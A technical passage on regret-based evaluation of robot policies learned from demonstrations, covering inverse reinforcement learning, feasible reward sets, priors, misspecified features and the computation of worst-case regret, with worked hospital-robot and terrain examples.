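| Value of entering grey ground | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
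| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

(The paper's formula subtracts this number from the reward, but its text describes positive values as favourable, and this calculation follows the text.) The mean is +5, so a policy that maximises expected return crosses. For a single entry, ignoring path length, crossing has a regret of 500 or 40 in the two bad cases and 0 otherwise, and avoiding has a regret of 40 or 50 in the two good cases. The mean regret is 27 for crossing and 32 for avoiding, the same difference of 5. The 0.95 quantile is also lower for crossing, at 40 against 50, because the disaster has a probability of exactly 5%. CVaR at the same level is 500 for crossing and 50 for avoiding.

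In the experiment, the robot went straight through the grey ground at high λ, partly avoided it at λ = 0.45, and took a longer path almost entirely outside it at low λ. The policy that considered only the tail (λ = 0) was no better than the λ = 0.2 policy on expected return or CVaR, and worse on at least one. Javed and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, because a reward function enters or leaves the tail abruptly as the policy changes.

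They also trained robots from people's preferences between pairs of demonstrations. The most informative comparison is with Bayesian REX, which infers a posterior over reward functions from these preferences and then optimises the mean reward. PG-BROIL uses the same inference method but optimises the weighted objective.

| Task and measure | Bayesian REX | PG-BROIL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TrashBot: pieces of trash collected | 1.6 | 8.4 |
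| TrashBot: steps in the forbidden border | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Robot arm: steps at the target | 94.5 | 102.0 |
| Robot arm: steps in the uncertain region | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Atari Boxing: hits scored minus hits taken | 1.6 | 23.9 |

In TrashBot, a robot should pick up trash in a white area and stay out of its grey border. Three pairs of demonstrations were not enough to show whether being in the white area was good in itself or only because the trash was there. The mean reward gave the white area about the same weight as trash, so the robot had little reason to collect any. Many of the sampled reward functions gave the white area a negative weight, and a robot that stood around did badly under those. Javed and colleagues attribute PG-BROIL's success to hedging against this possibility.

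The robot arm's demonstrations never included the uncertain region, so its weight could be anything from −1 to +1. Because the mean happened to be positive, Bayesian REX often sent the arm there.

These gains are in performance on the intended task, which protecting the tail does not guarantee. Hedging helped because the mean reward was a poor guide to the intended objective, and it need not help when the mean is about right. For TrashBot and Boxing, the table also gives PG-BROIL's results at its best λ, and the difference of 7.5 steps at the target is small next to standard deviations of 60 and 70. None of the BROIL or PG-BROIL experiments measures regret against the optimal policy. They support looking at the tail, but the case for measuring that tail as regret depends more on the comparison with maximin.

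### Goals that training rarely tests

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained policies on regret against the optimum, but they addressed a different kind of uncertainty, in which the designers know the reward function but not which goal the policy has learned. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a policy remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training. In one task, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is almost always in the top left corner. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner scores nearly as well in training as one that has learned to go to the cheese.

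Maximising expected return allows this because rare mazes have little effect on the average. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the training mazes. A corner-seeking policy loses at most 1 in each of those mazes, so its average return is within 0.01 of the optimum. A training process that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may stop at this policy. If the cheese is always away from the corner after training, the policy can lose almost all of the achievable return.

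Minimax regret removes this possibility because an adversary chooses the mazes. If a policy always seeks the corner, the adversary picks mazes from the rare 1%, where the policy's regret is high. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within 0.01 of the minimax regret loses at most 0.01 on average on any later mix of mazes.

The theorem assumes the policy can observe which maze it is in. One policy can then be optimal in every maze, so the minimax regret is 0. The hospital robot does not observe which reward function is true, and in the three-policy example even the best choice has a worst-case regret of 3. Minimising worst-case regret therefore gives a weaker guarantee when the objective is unknown.

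The experiments used three grid-world tasks: the cheese in the corner, a cheese that usually lies on a dish, and a maze with keys and chests in which the mouse may learn to hoard keys. The researchers varied the share of training mazes that distinguish the intended goal from its substitute from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried 0 and 1. (They write this share as α, which is unrelated to a quantile level.) They tested every policy only on distinguishing mazes.

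The standard method, domain randomisation, samples mazes from the fixed training distribution. The two regret-based methods, prioritised level replay and ACCEL, store mazes on which the current policy has high estimated regret and train on those. Prioritised level replay can only reuse mazes it has already sampled, whereas ACCEL also edits stored mazes to produce similar ones.

In the corner and keys tasks, domain randomisation learned the wrong goal until about 10% of the training mazes were distinguishing mazes. In the dish task, 1% was enough. All the regret-based methods learned the right goal at 1% in the corner task. When ACCEL was given the exact optimal return of each maze, it learned the right goal in all three tasks at every share of distinguishing mazes above zero. When the share was zero, the regret-based methods could succeed only if the edits could create distinguishing mazes.

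When ACCEL had to estimate the optimal return, it did worse than domain randomisation in the keys task. Its estimate for each maze was the highest return the mouse had achieved there. Chests are scarce in this task's distinguishing mazes, so the mouse rarely achieves a high return in them by chance. The estimated optimum is then too low, and so is the estimated regret, so ACCEL neglects these mazes, which matter most.

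Some of the test mazes had no solution. Regret is a good measure for these because it is zero for every policy in a maze where no policy can score. An adversary that looks for the lowest return may choose such mazes, even though the mouse can learn nothing from them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training on the worst return can also produce goal misgeneralisation when even the best policy gets a low return in some situations.

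### What low regret fails to certify

Regret measures only how much better another policy could have done, so unsolvable mazes don't affect it. Harm that every available policy causes doesn't affect it either. Suppose that under R3 the patient's condition means that any movement does damage and so does staying in place, which lowers all three returns by 50. The returns under R3 are then −70 for A, −43 for B and −50 for C. Every regret stays the same, and B still has a worst-case regret of 3. An evaluator who reports only that number does not disclose that B may seriously hurt the patient.

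Averaging over runs can also hide rare, severe accidents. B's return of 7 could mean 7 on every run, or it could mean 8 on 999 runs out of 1,000 and −992 on the remaining one. Expected return is the same in both cases, and so is regret under every reward function. The average treats the accident correctly if −992 is the right value for it, but not if that value is wrong or if the hospital wants to keep such accidents below a certain frequency whatever the gains on other runs.

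The CVaR of regret does not help here, because its tail consists of reward functions, not runs. RAIL, another method that Javed and colleagues tested, penalises bad runs but works with a single reward function, and it collected only 1.1 pieces of trash in TrashBot. An evaluator who worries about both bad runs and uncertainty over the reward function has to measure both risks.

Discounting also reduces the weight of late accidents. With γ = 0.95, a loss of 100 at step 100 lowers the return by only about 0.6. A policy can therefore have low regret even if it does something terrible late.

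A recent result in control theory shows how far regret and safety can diverge. Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, studies a system whose deviation from its target changes according to

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t),

where u is the controller's correction and w is an outside disturbance of at most 1 in size. The controller knows only that the constant a lies between −Δ and Δ. Ho proves that the smallest peak deviation any controller can guarantee is 1 + Δ. The controller that achieves this keeps track of the values of a that fit the data so far and acts as if a were the midpoint of that range.

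Regret in this setting is the total deviation over time minus the total for a controller that knows a. If Δ = 9, a = 1 and the only disturbance is an initial one of 0.1, the deviation stays at 0.1 forever, because it is too small to rule out any value of a and the controller never corrects it. The controller's regret grows by 0.1 per step and reaches 1,000 after 10,001 steps, although its deviation can never exceed 10 under any disturbances.

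Ho then adds test inputs to the same controller that grow larger and further apart over time. Its worst-case regret now grows only with the square root of time, but its deviation has no upper limit. In the long run, ranking by regret puts this dangerous controller above the one with the best possible peak deviation. The ranking reverses if one counts the steps on which the deviation exceeds a threshold just above 1 instead of adding up the deviations. Ho concludes that regret cannot be used to certify safety.

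The result does not apply directly to a policy learned from demonstrations. In Ho's problem, the cost function is known and the dynamics are unknown, whereas the hospital robot's evaluator knows the dynamics but not the objective. Ho's controllers also keep learning, and their regret is cumulative and undiscounted, as in online learning. Both kinds of regret still compare totals, so good results at other moments can offset a large loss at one moment.

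A defender of regret can accept all this and reply that regret was always meant to be used with absolute limits on what the robot may do. Regret measures how much a policy loses through a wrong choice of objective. Ho makes a similar distinction in describing the peak as the natural criterion for constraints that a system must never violate.

For the three policies, an evaluator could require that no return fall below −10 under any plausible reward function. This excludes A. In the version where every return under R3 is 50 lower, it excludes all three, so the evaluator should look for an option outside the list, such as leaving the task to a nurse. However, a limit on returns, like maximin, depends on the zero of each reward function. The hospital can avoid this dependence by limiting something measurable, such as the force on the patient's back at any moment, and it can set that limit without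 inferring anything from demonstrations.

Such a limit also changes the regrets, because a policy that breaks it should no longer count as available. If the short cut exceeds the permitted force, B's 7 is the best remaining return under R1, and B's worst-case regret falls from 3 to 0.

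## Specifying which objectives remain possible

Policy A's worst-case regret was 27 because the example's list of three reward functions included R3. Without R3, it would have been 3. A real evaluator has to build such a list from demonstrations, answers to questions and assumptions.

The evaluator can turn the feedback into constraints and keep every reward function that satisfies them, which gives the feasible set. Alternatively, the evaluator can use the feedback to update a prior over reward functions, which gives the reward posterior.

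### Turning feedback into constraints

Regret also helps to build the feasible set when applied to the demonstrator instead of the robot. If the nurse acted optimally, her true reward function R satisfies Regret(nurse, R) = 0. If her mistakes reduced her return by at most t, it satisfies Regret(nurse, R) ≤ t. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) defines feasible sets for both cases and also allows a lower limit on regret for a demonstrator who is known to make mistakes.

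A preference between two recordings gives another kind of constraint. If the nurse watches both and prefers the second, R must give the second at least as high a return as the first. With linear rewards, this is a linear inequality on the weights. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Filippo Lazzati and Alberto Maria Metelli list further forms of feedback. A person can compare whole policies, for example by watching two colleagues at work and saying who does the job better. She can also choose between the same two recordings many times, with some random variation in her answers. Under the usual model of such choices, picking the second recording 75% of the time means its return is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1.

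In the terrain example, allowing the nurse a regret of up to 0.1 raises the upper limit on the white penalty a from 0.283 to 0.314. Suppose she also watches one robot walk over seven white cells and another reach the same place by crossing a white cell, a red cell and another white cell. If she prefers the seven white cells, a is at most 0.209, and if she prefers the route through the red cell, a is at least 0.209.

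Setting t too low can exclude the true objective. Suppose the nurse's real white penalty is 0.35 and she took the detour by mistake, incurring a regret of 0.21. An evaluator who assumes she acted optimally reports a worst-case regret of 0.57 for the way round from the second starting point, but its regret under her real objective is 0.93.

Several imperfect demonstrators can narrow the set of possible reward functions more than any one of them could. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, set a limit on each demonstrator's regret and keep only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within its limit. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set, and is certain to shrink it if the new demonstrator's limit is below α/n, where α is the share of discounted time that the new demonstrator spends on state-action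 pairs nobody has demonstrated before, and n is the number of pairs already covered. With α = 0.2 and n = 50, this threshold is 0.004. The condition looks strict because each reward function's values sum to 1 over all state-action pairs, so individual rewards are tiny.

Kim and colleagues tested the method in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each simulated demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They picked one reward function from the feasible set and measured how suboptimal the policy that is optimal under the true reward was under the one they picked. This error fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. With maximum entropy IRL it hardly changed (0.564 to 0.550). These figures describe one well-chosen reward function, but an evaluator also has to consider the worst one in the set. The experiment fixed every limit at 0.1. When the right limits are unknown,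 they suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them gradually.

In large state spaces, estimating the whole feasible set takes too much data. Lazzati and colleagues prove this even for problems where rewards and transitions are linear in known features. They propose testing one candidate reward function at a time by estimating the demonstrator's regret under it. In these linear problems, the data required for the test grow with the number of features, not the number of states. The test works well for an evaluator who already has a list of candidates, but it can't find a dangerous reward function missing from the list.

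### When no policy can pass

Whether the feedback is sufficient depends on what the evaluator wants to do with it. The framework in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* therefore describes each use by a set of possible choices x and a loss L(R, x), the cost of choosing x if R is the true reward function. In imitation, the loss is the difference in return from the demonstrator. In planning, x is a policy and the loss is its regret. Lazzati and Metelli recommend the choice whose largest loss over the feasible set is smallest, and they call that loss the uninformativeness of the feedback:

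I = min over x of max L(R, x), with the maximum over all R in the feasible set.

For planning, the uninformativeness is the minimax regret, which is the lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve. If a hospital accepts a worst-case regret of at most 0.3 and the uninformativeness is 0.35, no policy can pass, and further training won't help. The evaluator has to collect more feedback or relax the requirement.

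The table gives the uninformativeness for the terrain example, assuming the robot can only take one of the two routes from the second starting point or choose between them at random.

| Feedback | Range of a | Worst-case regret, shortcut | Worst-case regret, way round | Uninformativeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal detour | 0 to 0.283 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Detour with regret up to 0.1 | 0 to 0.314 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
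| Optimal detour, prefers seven white cells | 0 to 0.209 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Optimal detour, prefers the crossing | 0.209 to 0.283 | 0 | 0.57 | 0 |

In the first row, the best policy takes the shortcut with probability 0.39, which makes its regret 0.35 at both ends of the range. After one comparison, whichever way the nurse answers, some policy meets the threshold of 0.3, but it may not be the one the robot has learned. For example, if she prefers the seven white cells, a robot that takes the shortcut still has a worst-case regret of 0.90.

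Earlier work by Skalse and colleagues asked whether all feasible reward functions lead to the same decision. The new framework also covers cases where they almost do. In a simplified version of the paper's example, action 1 pays 1 under one reward function and 0.9 under another, while action 2 pays 0 and 1. Neither action is optimal under both, but always taking action 1 loses at most 0.1. (The paper recommends mixing the two equally, which is a slip, because an equal mixture loses 0.5 under the first reward function. The best mixture takes action 1 ten times out of eleven and loses at most 0.09.)

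Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates the difference in return between two given policies, which is an easier problem than computing minimax regret. This difference is linear in the reward, and the constraints that Rob-ReL accepts define a convex set of rewards, so the algorithm can find the smallest and largest possible differences, m and M. It returns the midpoint, (M + m)/2, and reports half the range, (M − m)/2, as the largest possible error.

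In a demonstration of Rob-ReL, a simulated person, Alice, has preferences about objects on a three-lane road, and the method estimates how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. After six pieces of feedback, the difference could still be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. This range includes zero, so the feedback was not enough to determine which policy Alice prefers. Rob-ReL returned 0.2 with an error of at most 0.82, and the true value was 0.39. A method that picked an arbitrary feasible reward function could have been wrong by 1.64.

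An evaluator who compares a new policy with a trusted baseline needs only one end of this range, the largest possible shortfall. However, the guarantee for finite data requires a reward function that satisfies every constraint strictly. Because regret is never negative, no reward function can do this if t = 0, so the evaluator has to allow the demonstrator some regret.

### Updating probabilities by hand

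The posterior requires a model of how the demonstrator chooses actions. Most Bayesian IRL uses the Boltzmann model, including recent work such as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026):

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a, R)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b, R)), with the sum over all actions b available in s.

Q(s, a, R) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally under R afterwards. When the rationality parameter β is 0, the demonstrator picks actions at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best one.

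The likelihood P(D | R) of a set of demonstrations D is the product of the probabilities of all demonstrated actions under R. Bayes' rule then gives P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) P(R), where P(R) is the prior. The transition probabilities are the same for every R, so they cancel, as *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows. An evaluator needs only the ratio of likelihoods and the ratio of priors to compare two reward functions. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) uses this fact for rewards that depend on history.

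For example, suppose that only two reward functions are possible in the terrain example, with white and red penalties in the ratio 1 to 3 or 1 to 9. At the first starting point, the nurse can go straight on, towards the red cell, or turn off onto the detour. She turns off. With β = 5, the update is:

| | Ratio 1 to 3 | Ratio 1 to 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Q of going straight on | −1.13 | −0.99 |
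| Q of turning off | −1.02 | −0.41 |
| Likelihood of turning off | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Posterior | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Turning off is the better action under both reward functions, but a mistake would have lost more reward under the second, so her turning off is evidence for the second. This evidence changes which route has the lower mean regret from the second starting point. The mean rises from 0.19 to 0.23 for the shortcut and falls from 0.20 to 0.16 for the way round. The worst-case regrets remain 0.38 and 0.40, because both reward functions are still possible.

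The Boltzmann model gives every action a positive probability under every reward function, so demonstrations never rule out any reward function. The worst case over all reward functions with positive posterior probability is therefore the same as the worst case over the prior, however many demonstrations there are. An evaluator who wants the worst case to depend on the data has to use a feasible set or discard the least probable reward functions.

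The model also treats each action as independent evidence. If the nurse makes the same turn ten times, the posterior probability of the second reward function rises to 98%. That is too high if she is following a habit and would have turned off under either objective. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that other models of imperfect choice fit into the same framework, each with its own likelihood. A wrong β has the same effect as rescaling the reward, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows for a closely related model. It is therefore often less serious than a wrong model, provided that the rescaled reward stays within the allowed bounds.

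### Bounds and priors are not neutral

Feedback alone often leaves the feasible set unbounded. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives an example in which every policy then has infinite worst-case regret, so the evaluator cannot compare policies. An expert demonstrates in one environment, and the robot then works in another. One reward function that fits the demonstration gives a reward of k per step everywhere except in the starting state. In the new environment, the expert's action keeps the robot in the starting state. With γ = 0.9, a robot that copies the expert therefore has a regret of 9k, and k can be arbitrarily large. For every other policy, a different reward function that fits the demonstration also makes the regret arbitrarily large.

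The evaluator therefore has to bound the set of possible objectives, and the shape of the bound affects the worst-case regret. The terrain figures assume that the two penalties sum to 1. If each penalty can instead be anything from 0 to 1, the worst-case regret of the way round rises from 0.57 to 0.80, even though the possible ratios between the penalties are the same.

Priors raise a similar problem. Lazzati and Metelli prove that even a uniform prior, which looks uninformative, can make some policies more likely to be optimal than others. Ramachandran and Amir proposed a uniform prior that gives equal weight to every reward function whose values all lie between −1 and 1, a hypercube with one dimension per reward value. Brown and colleagues also used a uniform prior, while noting that other priors can include knowledge about the task or the demonstrator.

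Their example has two states with two actions each. In the first state, the robot can stay or move to the second state, and in the second state both actions keep it there. This gives four deterministic policies. Suppose γ is close to 1, so that only the three rewards the robot can receive forever matter: one for staying in the first state and one for each action in the second. The policy that stays in the first state and takes action 1 in the second is optimal if staying has the highest reward and action 1 the second highest, which has a probability of 1/6, not 1/4.

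Moving is optimal with probability 2/3 because the second state has two chances of offering a high reward and the first has only one. If the designer had given the second state nine actions, each with its own reward, the probability would be 90%. An evaluator can therefore create a strong prior preference just by describing one part of the environment in more detail.

Lazzati and Metelli remove this preference by limiting the values and advantages that a reward function implies, instead of the rewards themselves. An action's advantage is how much it gains or loses compared with the best action. Under a uniform prior over this new set, all deterministic policies are equally likely to be optimal in the demonstrator's environment. The reward centroid is the average of the reward functions that fit the demonstrations. Under this prior, if the demonstrator is optimal, the centroid is 1 for each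 demonstrated action and 0 for the alternatives in the same state, up to rescaling. If the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, it is the logarithm of the ratio between an action's probability and that of the most common action in the same state. For example, if the demonstrator picks one action 80% of the time and another 20%, their rewards are 0 and −1.39.

The centroid is a posterior mean, so a robot that plans with it minimises mean regret. In grid worlds where the new environment reversed the direction of every movement, the resulting policies largely repeated the demonstrated actions. But the centroid is an average, and an evaluator who wants a quantile or CVaR still needs the whole distribution. The prior may also not treat policies equally in the new environment. For a quantile, I think equal treatment matters less than a realistic prior, because a 95% quantile is a claim about what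 this nurse probably wants, and nurses are not equally likely to want every possible policy. Lazzati and Metelli use their prior as a mathematical tool and do not claim that real experts' objectives follow it.

### Best case, worst case and average case

Lazzati and Metelli sort existing methods by how they handle the remaining ambiguity. Best-case methods pick any feasible reward function and optimise it, which works well if the guess is right. Worst-case methods minimise the largest regret over a bounded feasible set. Average-case methods minimise the mean regret under a prior. In the terrain example, the best-case criterion doesn't distinguish between the routes, since each has zero regret under some feasible reward function. The other two criteria favour the way round if the robot must commit to one route and all feasible values of a are equally likely.

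They prefer the average case and raise three objections to the worst-case criterion, which is their own and comes from the framework that defines uninformativeness. The criterion may be too conservative, nobody knows what bias a particular bound introduces, and finding the largest regret is computationally hard in general because it means maximising a convex function.

The first objection matters less to an evaluator than to someone choosing a policy, because an evaluator can report the worst case next to the mean and let the hospital decide how cautious to be. The second objection also applies to averages, since both criteria need a bound or a prior, and averages can change even between priors that cover the same reward functions. The computational objection is the most serious in practice, although how serious it is depends on the number of features and policies.

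### Objectives outside the model

None of these criteria helps if the nurse's objective is missing from the collection. Suppose six of the nine cells on the way round pass sleeping patients whom she does not want to wake. Noise is then a third feature, with an expected count of 3.80 on the way round and 0 on the shortcut. If she puts half her weight on noise and splits the rest between white and red in the ratio 1 to 9, the way round has a regret of 1.71. An evaluator whose model contains only white and red will never find a regret above 0.57 for the way round, whether they use the maximum, a quantile or the CVaR, because all of these are calculated from regrets that leave out noise.

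A missing feature can even make the evaluator more confident. Suppose the five-cell detour from the first starting point also passes sleeping patients, so the nurse takes a quiet route over seven white cells instead. In the white-and-red model, walking two extra white cells is optimal only if white ground carries no penalty. This leaves a single reward function, with a = 0, under which the way round from the second starting point is optimal. The evaluator would report a worst-case regret of 0 for that route, although its true regret is 1.71.

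*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes the same problem with physical corrections. A person pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay farther from her. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but the push also changes its distance from the table, so it learns to move closer to the table.

A posterior distributes probability among the modelled objectives without testing whether any of them is right. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) proposes that a robot should estimate how well these objectives explain a person's behaviour, and use this estimate to decide how much to learn from that behaviour. The paper applies the method to a seven-joint robot arm learning from both demonstrations and corrections.

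An evaluator can make a similar check by finding the reward function under which the demonstrator has the lowest regret. If her regret is high even under that function, something is probably missing from the model. The check misses the problem in the seven-cell example because a = 0 fits perfectly. If the evaluator knew from another source that white ground carries a penalty of at least 0.05, no reward function would fit, and the empty feasible set would reveal the problem.

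More data of the same kind may not help either. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), a theoretical paper on learning policies from a fixed dataset, proves that for every learning method there is a true reward function outside the model that forces regret of the order of

√(Cε) + R_max √(C log|F| / N).

Here ε is the average squared error of the model's best approximation to the true reward, C measures how poorly the data cover the situations that matter, R_max is the largest reward, |F| is the number of reward functions in the model, and N is the number of data points. Only the second term shrinks as N grows, so with C = 4 and ε = 0.01, the first term stays at 0.2, up to a constant factor. The hardest case can change with N, so the theorem does not imply that data are useless in any particular problem.

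### Checking the collection

The most direct way to check for missing features is to add candidates one at a time and recompute the regrets. In the terrain example, adding noise as a feature while keeping the sum of the penalties at 1 raises the worst-case regret of the way round from 0.57 to 3.80. The shortcut stays at 0.90, so it becomes the better single route, and the uninformativeness rises from 0.35 to 0.73. Adding a feature this way can never lower the worst case, because all the old reward functions remain in the set. A large rise therefore doesn't show that the nurse cares about noise, but it is a good reason to ask her.

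Some evidence suggests that superfluous features do little harm to learning. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) tests a method in which one agent infers another's reward function to influence the other's behaviour. With two or five irrelevant features added, the method still outperformed a baseline that exerted no influence. Fixing three weights at 1, 1 and 1 instead of their true values of 8, 3 and 8 barely hurt performance, because the data contained little information about those features and the method already suppressed them. Each test used only three random seeds. The fixed-weight result is also less reassuring for a robot that will work in a different setting, where a feature that hardly mattered in the demonstrations may matter a great deal.

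Varying the prior is just as easy. The table compares the uniform prior on a with two priors that spread the ratio of the red penalty to the white one evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about 2.5 up to a cap:

| Prior over feasible reward functions | Mean regret, shortcut | Mean regret, way round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform in a | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Log-uniform ratio, up to 100 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Log-uniform ratio, up to 8 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

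Which route looks better depends on the cap, and the demonstration provides no information about the cap. When a ranking depends on the prior like this, the evaluator should report the range of results and ask for feedback on the ratio.

The recordings may also lack something the nurse knew at the time, such as a wince from the patient that made her change course. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a hidden variable to the reward function for each demonstration to stand in for whatever the recording lacks. It then estimates how much information that variable would have to carry to explain the recorded actions. The larger the amount, the less we can trust the data.

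Evaluators can also test the limits of the feasible set with objectives written by people who know the work. For example, they can ask several nurses how to weigh speed, comfort and noise, then compute the demonstrator's regret under each answer. If the set excludes an objective that experienced nurses consider reasonable, t or the bound on the weights may be too tight.

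## Computing the largest regret over a set of objectives

A policy's worst-case regret is simplest to compute when the set of possible objectives is a finite list, such as the answers of several nurses. The evaluator solves one planning problem for each reward function on the list, calculates the policy's regret under each, and takes the largest. With linear rewards, the policy's return is a single dot product, so nearly all the computation goes into planning. The optimal returns do not depend on the policy under evaluation, so comparing ten policies over 2,000 reward functions requires solving 2,000 planning problems rather than 20,000.

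Feedback rarely narrows the possible reward functions to a finite list. With linear rewards, preferences and demonstrations usually give linear inequalities on the weights. The weights that satisfy all of them form a polytope, a flat-sided shape like a polygon, but in any number of dimensions. It usually contains infinitely many reward functions.

### Why the worst case lies at a corner

Regret under linear rewards can be written as

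Regret(π, w) = max over g of w·(μ(g) − μ(π)),

where g ranges over all rival policies. For a fixed rival, the expression is linear in the weights w. Regret is the highest of these linear functions at each w, which makes it convex: halfway between two weight vectors, for example, it is never above the average of the regrets at the two ends. Every point of a bounded polytope is a weighted average of its corners, or vertices, so no point can have a higher regret than the worst vertex. In the terrain example, the vertices were the two ends of the range of a, and each route had its largest regret at one of them.

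Suppose a robot has to cross ground with mud and sand. Each unit of mud adds a penalty of m, and each unit of sand adds s. The evaluator knows only that 0 ≤ s ≤ m ≤ 1, so the possible pairs (m, s) form a triangle with vertices (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Regret is the policy's total penalty minus the lowest total penalty of any policy.

| Policy | Mud and sand counts | Cost | Regret at (0, 0) | Regret at (1, 0) | Regret at (1, 1) | Maximum |
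| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 4, 0 | 4m | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Y | 0, 6 | 6s | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 2, 2 | 2m + 2s | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Testing only typical costs would have missed the problem, since Y and Z both cost 2 and have no regret at the centre of the triangle, (2/3, 1/3). Random sampling is also unlikely to get close to the maximum. If the evaluator draws cost pairs uniformly from the triangle, only about one in 800 gives Y a regret above 1.9, so a list of 100 pairs has a 12% chance of containing one. The largest regret in a list sampled from a polytope is a lower bound on the worst case, but a safety claim needs an upper bound.

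The vertex argument needs flat sides. If the evaluator fixes the scale with the L2 norm, the set has a curved boundary and the worst weights can lie anywhere along it. Normalised regret causes a different difficulty, because dividing by the random policy's regret can destroy convexity. A threshold t on normalised regret can still be checked at the vertices if t is at most 1. The requirement Regret(π, R) ≤ t × Regret(random, R) is the same as

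(1 − t) V(π_R, R) − V(π, R) + t V(random, R) ≤ 0,

and the left-hand side is convex in the weights when t ≤ 1. A policy that meets a threshold of 0.3 at every vertex therefore meets it everywhere in the polytope.

Neither Y nor Z has a maximum regret below 2, but a robot that tosses a fair coin to choose between them does. Its expected counts are (1, 4), so its expected cost is 1 at (1, 0), where the best policy costs 0, and 5 at (1, 1), where the best costs 4. Its largest regret is therefore 1. Mixing helps because Y and Z do badly under different costs, and an even split is the best possible mixture of the three policies. However, this regret is an average over the coin toss. If sand is free, half the runs have a regret of 2 and the other half have none.

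### Why the general problem is still hard

A polytope can have far too many vertices to check. If each of k weights has its own lower and upper limit, the polytope is a box with 2^k vertices. Ten features give 1,024 planning problems, which is manageable. But if every state-action pair has its own reward, even a problem with ten states and five actions has 50 unknown rewards and about 10¹⁵ vertices. A computer that solved a million planning problems per second would take about 36 years to check them all.

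Climbing from vertex to vertex does not reliably find the maximum either. Suppose the robot picks Y with probability 0.4 and Z with probability 0.6. Its regret is 1.2 at (1, 0), 0.8 at (1, 1), and lower in between. A search that starts near (1, 1) and moves only uphill stops at (1, 1) and returns 0.8.

Finding the policy with the smallest worst-case regret is harder still, since each candidate policy has its own worst reward function. Xu and Mannor (2009) proved that this problem is NP-hard but gave efficient algorithms for some cases. These include the case where the policy may be randomised and the possible reward functions form a short list or a polytope with few vertices. The evaluator then computes the optimal return for each reward function in the list, or each vertex, and solves one linear program for the policy.

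When the transitions are also uncertain, even comparing two policies can be hard. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses this to prove that minimising regret over general polytopes of possible models is hard. The proof constructs a problem in which the only decision is the probability x of using one of two given policies, and the largest regret is the greater of (1 − x)D and xE. If D and E are known, the best choice is x = D/(D + E), giving a regret of DE/(D + E). For Y and Z, D and E are both 2, so the regret is again 1. D is hard to find because it depends on how the two policies compare in the worst case.

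### Adding one constraint at a time

Regan and Boutilier generate only the reward functions that matter instead of listing all the vertices. They describe a policy by its visitation frequencies f(s, a), the discounted amount of time it spends taking action a in state s. These are expected feature counts with one feature per state-action pair, so the return is the dot product r·f. Linear equations describe the frequencies that policies, including randomised ones, can achieve.

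The algorithm alternates between two optimisation problems. The master problem takes a short list of reward functions, each paired with its best rival policy, and finds the policy whose largest regret over that list is smallest. The subproblem searches the whole polytope for the reward function and rival that give this policy the largest regret. If that regret is higher than the master problem's value, the algorithm adds the new pair to the list as a constraint and solves the master problem again. If the two values are equal, no reward function in the polytope gives the policy a larger regret than those on the list, so the policy is minimax optimal.

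For mud and sand, starting from an empty list and an arbitrary first policy X, the algorithm stops after three rounds:

| Round | Proposed policy | Largest regret on the list | Worst costs in the triangle | Largest regret in the triangle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | X | 0 | (1, 0) | 4 |
| 2 | Y | 0 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| 3 | half Y, half Z | 1 | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1 |

The algorithm can also stop early with a useful answer. The master problem's value is a lower bound on the minimax regret, because it includes only some of the reward functions. The subproblem gives the true worst-case regret of the proposed policy. After the second round, for instance, the evaluator knows that Y has a worst-case regret of 2 and that the minimax regret is between 0 and 2. In tests on 20 random problems with ten states and five actions, the gap between the two values shrank quickly in the early rounds.

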